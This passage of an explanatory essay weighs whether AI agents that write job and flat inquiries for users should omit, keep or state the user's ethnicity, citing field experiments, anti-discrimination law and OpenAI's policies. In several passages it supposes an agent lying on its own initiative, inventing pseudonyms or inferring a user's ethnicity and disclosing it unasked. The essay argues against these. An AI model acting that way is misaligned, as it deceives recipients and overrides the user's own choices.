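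Councillors answered 30.4 percent of the neutral emails from women and minority students and 38.2 percent of those that stated the student's identity. For white men, the rates were 31.5 and 29.2 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Women and minority students who stated their identity also got longer replies, but there was no detectable difference in how useful the replies were.

The effect appeared again when 1,169 undergraduates got a request for help from a graduate student called Demarcus Rivers. When he described himself as a Black man, 6.1 percent volunteered, compared with 3.4 percent when he didn't.

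The researchers' explanation is that a name and a statement work differently even if they reveal the same thing. A name can trigger a stereotype without the recipient thinking about prejudice. Someone who reads "as a Black man" may realise that ignoring the email could be discrimination, and reply to avoid feeling prejudiced. In an online experiment, people who read such a statement reported more of this motive, but the researchers measured the motive and didn't vary it, so it may not be the cause.

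The first emails went out in July 2020, seven weeks after the police killing of George Floyd, when American politicians were probably unusually alert to racism, so the effect could be weaker today. It could also wear off if agents added the same phrase to millions of requests.

### Why hiding and stating can both help

In the councillor experiment, the name revealed the sender's group whether or not the email mentioned it. The experiment therefore compares a visible identity with a stated one, and nobody in it had a hidden identity. With R again as the chance of a positive answer, the whitening and councillor experiments estimate

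R(hidden) − R(visible) and R(stated) − R(visible)

An agent deciding whether to state or omit a user's identity needs to know R(stated) − R(hidden). Subtracting one published result from the other doesn't give this difference, because one comes from employers and the other from politicians. To measure it, researchers would have to test all three versions on the same recipients.

The type of request probably explains much of the contrast. A councillor can advise every student who writes, and each reply takes him ten minutes. A landlord has only one flat, may have to live with his choice for years, and can always tell himself that another applicant was more suitable. The online experiment was closer to the landlord's choice, since participants had to recommend one of four students for a conference. Stating his identity raised the Black student's share of first places from 10.4 to 15.1 percent.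 That is still below the 25 percent an even split would have given him, though the other students may have written better emails.

The councillors also hadn't measurably discriminated by name, so the statement gave women and minority students an advantage where there was no clear gap to close. But when fictitious PhD students asked scientists for copies of articles, the scientists answered those with Nigerian and Pakistani names less often than those with German names. Nobody has tested whether a statement would have helped there.

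The evidence favours weaker identity cues in applications to typical employers and landlords. When a user asks a stranger for advice and their name will be visible anyway, stating their identity may help. Hiding it can backfire with recipients that would have favoured the user, such as the French firms that volunteered for anonymous hiring or the screening models that are biased towards Black names.

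### Whose choice it is

An agent needs to know more than which policy gets the most replies in each market, because users can want different things from a reply. One renter may want as many viewings as possible and hope to win landlords over in person. Another may want her name in the first message because she would rather be ignored by a landlord who dislikes foreigners than find out at the door.

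A user who hides their ethnicity from a landlord doesn't deprive him of anything he is entitled to, since he is not allowed to refuse them because of it. This is a good argument for letting users withhold their ethnicity, but a weaker one for an agent withholding it unasked, because the right belongs to the user, who may not want to exercise it. The same objection applies more strongly to stating identity unasked, because an agent can supply an omitted name in the next message but can't undo telling a landlord that the user is Muslim.

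Concealment can also harm the person whose identity is hidden. A commentary in INSEAD Knowledge describes people who whitened their résumés and were disturbed by it, as were their friends, partly because they had to remove volunteer work that ought to count in their favour. An agent can do the editing, but it can't remove the insult and may add to it, because a user who discovers that software has been deleting his name from his letters learns that its makers consider his name a disadvantage. He may also be caught out in an interview if he doesn't know which parts of his life the agent left out.

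An applicant who refuses to whiten their résumé may need more than twice as many applications to get an interview. Some people will accept this because they think employers should have to change, but an agent should not accept it on behalf of a user who only wants a job.

Leaving out a user's identity can also disqualify them. A scholarship for Indigenous students or a mentoring scheme for women requires applicants to state their identity. An agent that always left out such details would miss these opportunities, and the user would never hear about them. The agent should point them out and ask whether the user wants to apply. Many employers also collect demographic details on a separate, voluntary form, which an agent shouldn't fill in from what it remembers about the user.

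### Omission, pseudonyms and false statements

Whitening covers several practices, some more honest than others. A user called Wei James Chen could sign as "W. Chen", which is true but leaves something out. He could sign as "James Chen", which is also true, though it may give a landlord a different impression of him. If he signs as "Manuel Chen" and nobody calls him Manuel, he is using a pseudonym. If he adds that he was born in Madrid when he was born in Wenzhou, he is making a false statement.

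The same distinctions apply to the rest of a résumé. An agent can describe the treasurer of a Black engineers' society as the "treasurer of a student engineering society", which is vague but accurate. If it writes "Treasurer, Student Engineering Society" as though that were the organisation's name, an employer who checks will find no such society.

**Omitting** identity details is generally lawful in a first message. Neither US civil rights law nor the EU's Racial Equality Directive generally requires an applicant to volunteer their race or ethnic origin. The main complication is the European Commission's view that an agent dealing directly with a person should name its user. Once a later step requires the legal name, the application can't proceed without it.

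Using a pseudonym is riskier. American common law generally lets people go by any name they like, as long as they don't use it to defraud anyone. Someone whose friends have called him Luke for years can apply as Luke, and many employers ask for a preferred name. But a made-up name is a false answer if the form asks for a legal name. A false name on a rental credit check or lease could look like an attempt to hide debts or an eviction, even if the tenant only wanted to avoid prejudice.

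**A false statement** can lead to the user losing the flat or job, because a landlord or employer who relied on an important lie may be able to cancel the contract or dismiss the employee. It can also weaken a discrimination claim. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that an employer who discovers serious misconduct after an unlawful dismissal is still liable, but that the employee will usually recover less. Lower courts have applied this to lies in job applications, so even one false line written by an agent could reduce what the user recovers from an employer who discriminated.

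The law is more lenient about false answers when the recipient had no right to ask the question. German labour courts allow an applicant to lie in answer to an unlawful question, such as whether she is pregnant. That permission covers a woman who decides to lie in an interview to protect herself. Building an agent that lies on its own initiative would be rash, because the agent would have to judge correctly which questions are unlawful in each country.

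An agent can also misstate the user's identity by accident. A surname such as Chen doesn't show whether someone is an immigrant, was born in Spain or took the name by marriage. If the agent guesses and writes "as a Chinese immigrant", it may misinform the landlord as well as expose the user to discrimination.

### What OpenAI's rules require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, settle some of these questions. They forbid using OpenAI's services for deceit or impersonation, or to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include housing and employment. These actions include "submissions" that materially affect someone's interests. A complete job or rental application probably qualifies, while a short question about whether a flat is still free may not. When the user has to review an application, the agent can ask about identity at the same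 time.

The company also bars classifying people by personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes. The rule is presumably meant for those who profile other people, but an agent that infers its own user's ethnicity from a surname and tells a landlord does something uncomfortably similar.

OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) prohibits impersonating anyone without their consent or a legal right, so the agent may sign the user's own name with the user's permission. Using an invented name such as Manuel Chen doesn't impersonate a real person, but it could still break the rules because OpenAI also forbids using the agent to mislead others.

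In its *Model Spec* (2025), a since-replaced description of how its models should behave, OpenAI wanted models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It also wanted them to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. Sending an email that reveals the user's ethnicity is hard to reverse and depends on an assumption that the user consents to the disclosure.

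According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026 and rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. An agent could use this to remember that a user likes to sign with his full name. It could also wrongly assume that it may tell a landlord something he once mentioned in a private conversation.

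Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Model Spec similar in substance to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach models little about difficult cases. Whether to mention a user's background is a difficult case, because faithfulness to the user and honesty towards the recipient each allow several options.

OpenAI's rules also let a company that builds a product on its models limit what users can tell the model to do. A rental platform, for example, could require its agent to put a name in every inquiry, and a user who wanted to leave hers out would have to find another agent.

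### One flat inquiry under four policies

Suppose Wei Chen is looking for a flat in Madrid and gives his AI agent this note: "I'm Wei Chen, an engineer with a permanent contract. I'd like to see the flat this week." He adds nothing about his background.

The agent could **omit** Wei's name and write that an engineer with a permanent contract would like to see the flat. The Madrid experiment didn't test nameless messages, but if landlords treated this one like a message from Antonio García, Wei would get positive replies 88.5 percent of the time. If they guessed that he was foreign, the rate would be nearer 81 percent, and it could be lower still if they distrust people who don't give a name. The agent also has to consider which account it writes from, because Wei's own WhatsApp account shows his photograph and profile text. If it used a separate account, the agent rather than Wei might be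 the one dealing with the landlord, and European law would then require it to identify itself as an AI.

Under the **keep** policy, the agent tidies the note and leaves the name in. This is the only one of the four policies with a measured result for someone like Wei, 81.1 percent. Landlords won't be surprised at the viewing, and some of those who would have refused him will drop out early.

The agent could state Wei's identity by writing, "As a young Chinese man, I would be grateful for a viewing." Nobody has tested this on landlords. The councillor experiment gives some reason for hope, but Madrid's landlords penalised signs of foreignness, and this sentence draws attention to one. If Wei grew up in Madrid, saying so might work better, because it could have some of the effect that Manuel's name and profile had. The agent would need to know that it was true and that Wei wanted to mention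 it.

Before the first inquiry, the agent asks Wei whether to sign with his full name, use an initial or leave out his name until the viewing. It can save the answer for later inquiries, so it only has to ask once for forty messages. It should ask Antonio García the same question. If it asks only some users, it has to guess whose names might cause trouble, and being asked tells those users that theirs might.

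Wei also needs facts to choose well. The applicants who trusted employers' diversity statements chose freely too, and they chose badly. The agent could explain that, in one experiment, landlords replied to inquiries under a Chinese name about 7 percentage points less often than to those under a Spanish one. That is about three fewer replies in forty inquiries, and Wei may decide he would rather keep his name. For a man with a Moroccan name, the older Spanish figures imply about ten fewer replies in forty, and he might reasonably decide differently.

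The agent shouldn't suggest that Wei Chen apply as "Manuel Chen" unless he already uses that name, even though it did better than "Wei Chen" in the experiment. The measured advantage covers only the first reply, and Wei would have to explain at the viewing why he had given a different name.

Asking therefore seems best, but flats in Madrid can be taken within hours and Wei may be in a meeting. If he doesn't answer in time, the agent should send what he wrote, including his name, because he put it there himself. Until he replies, the agent should leave out any name or background it has only from his account or its memory.
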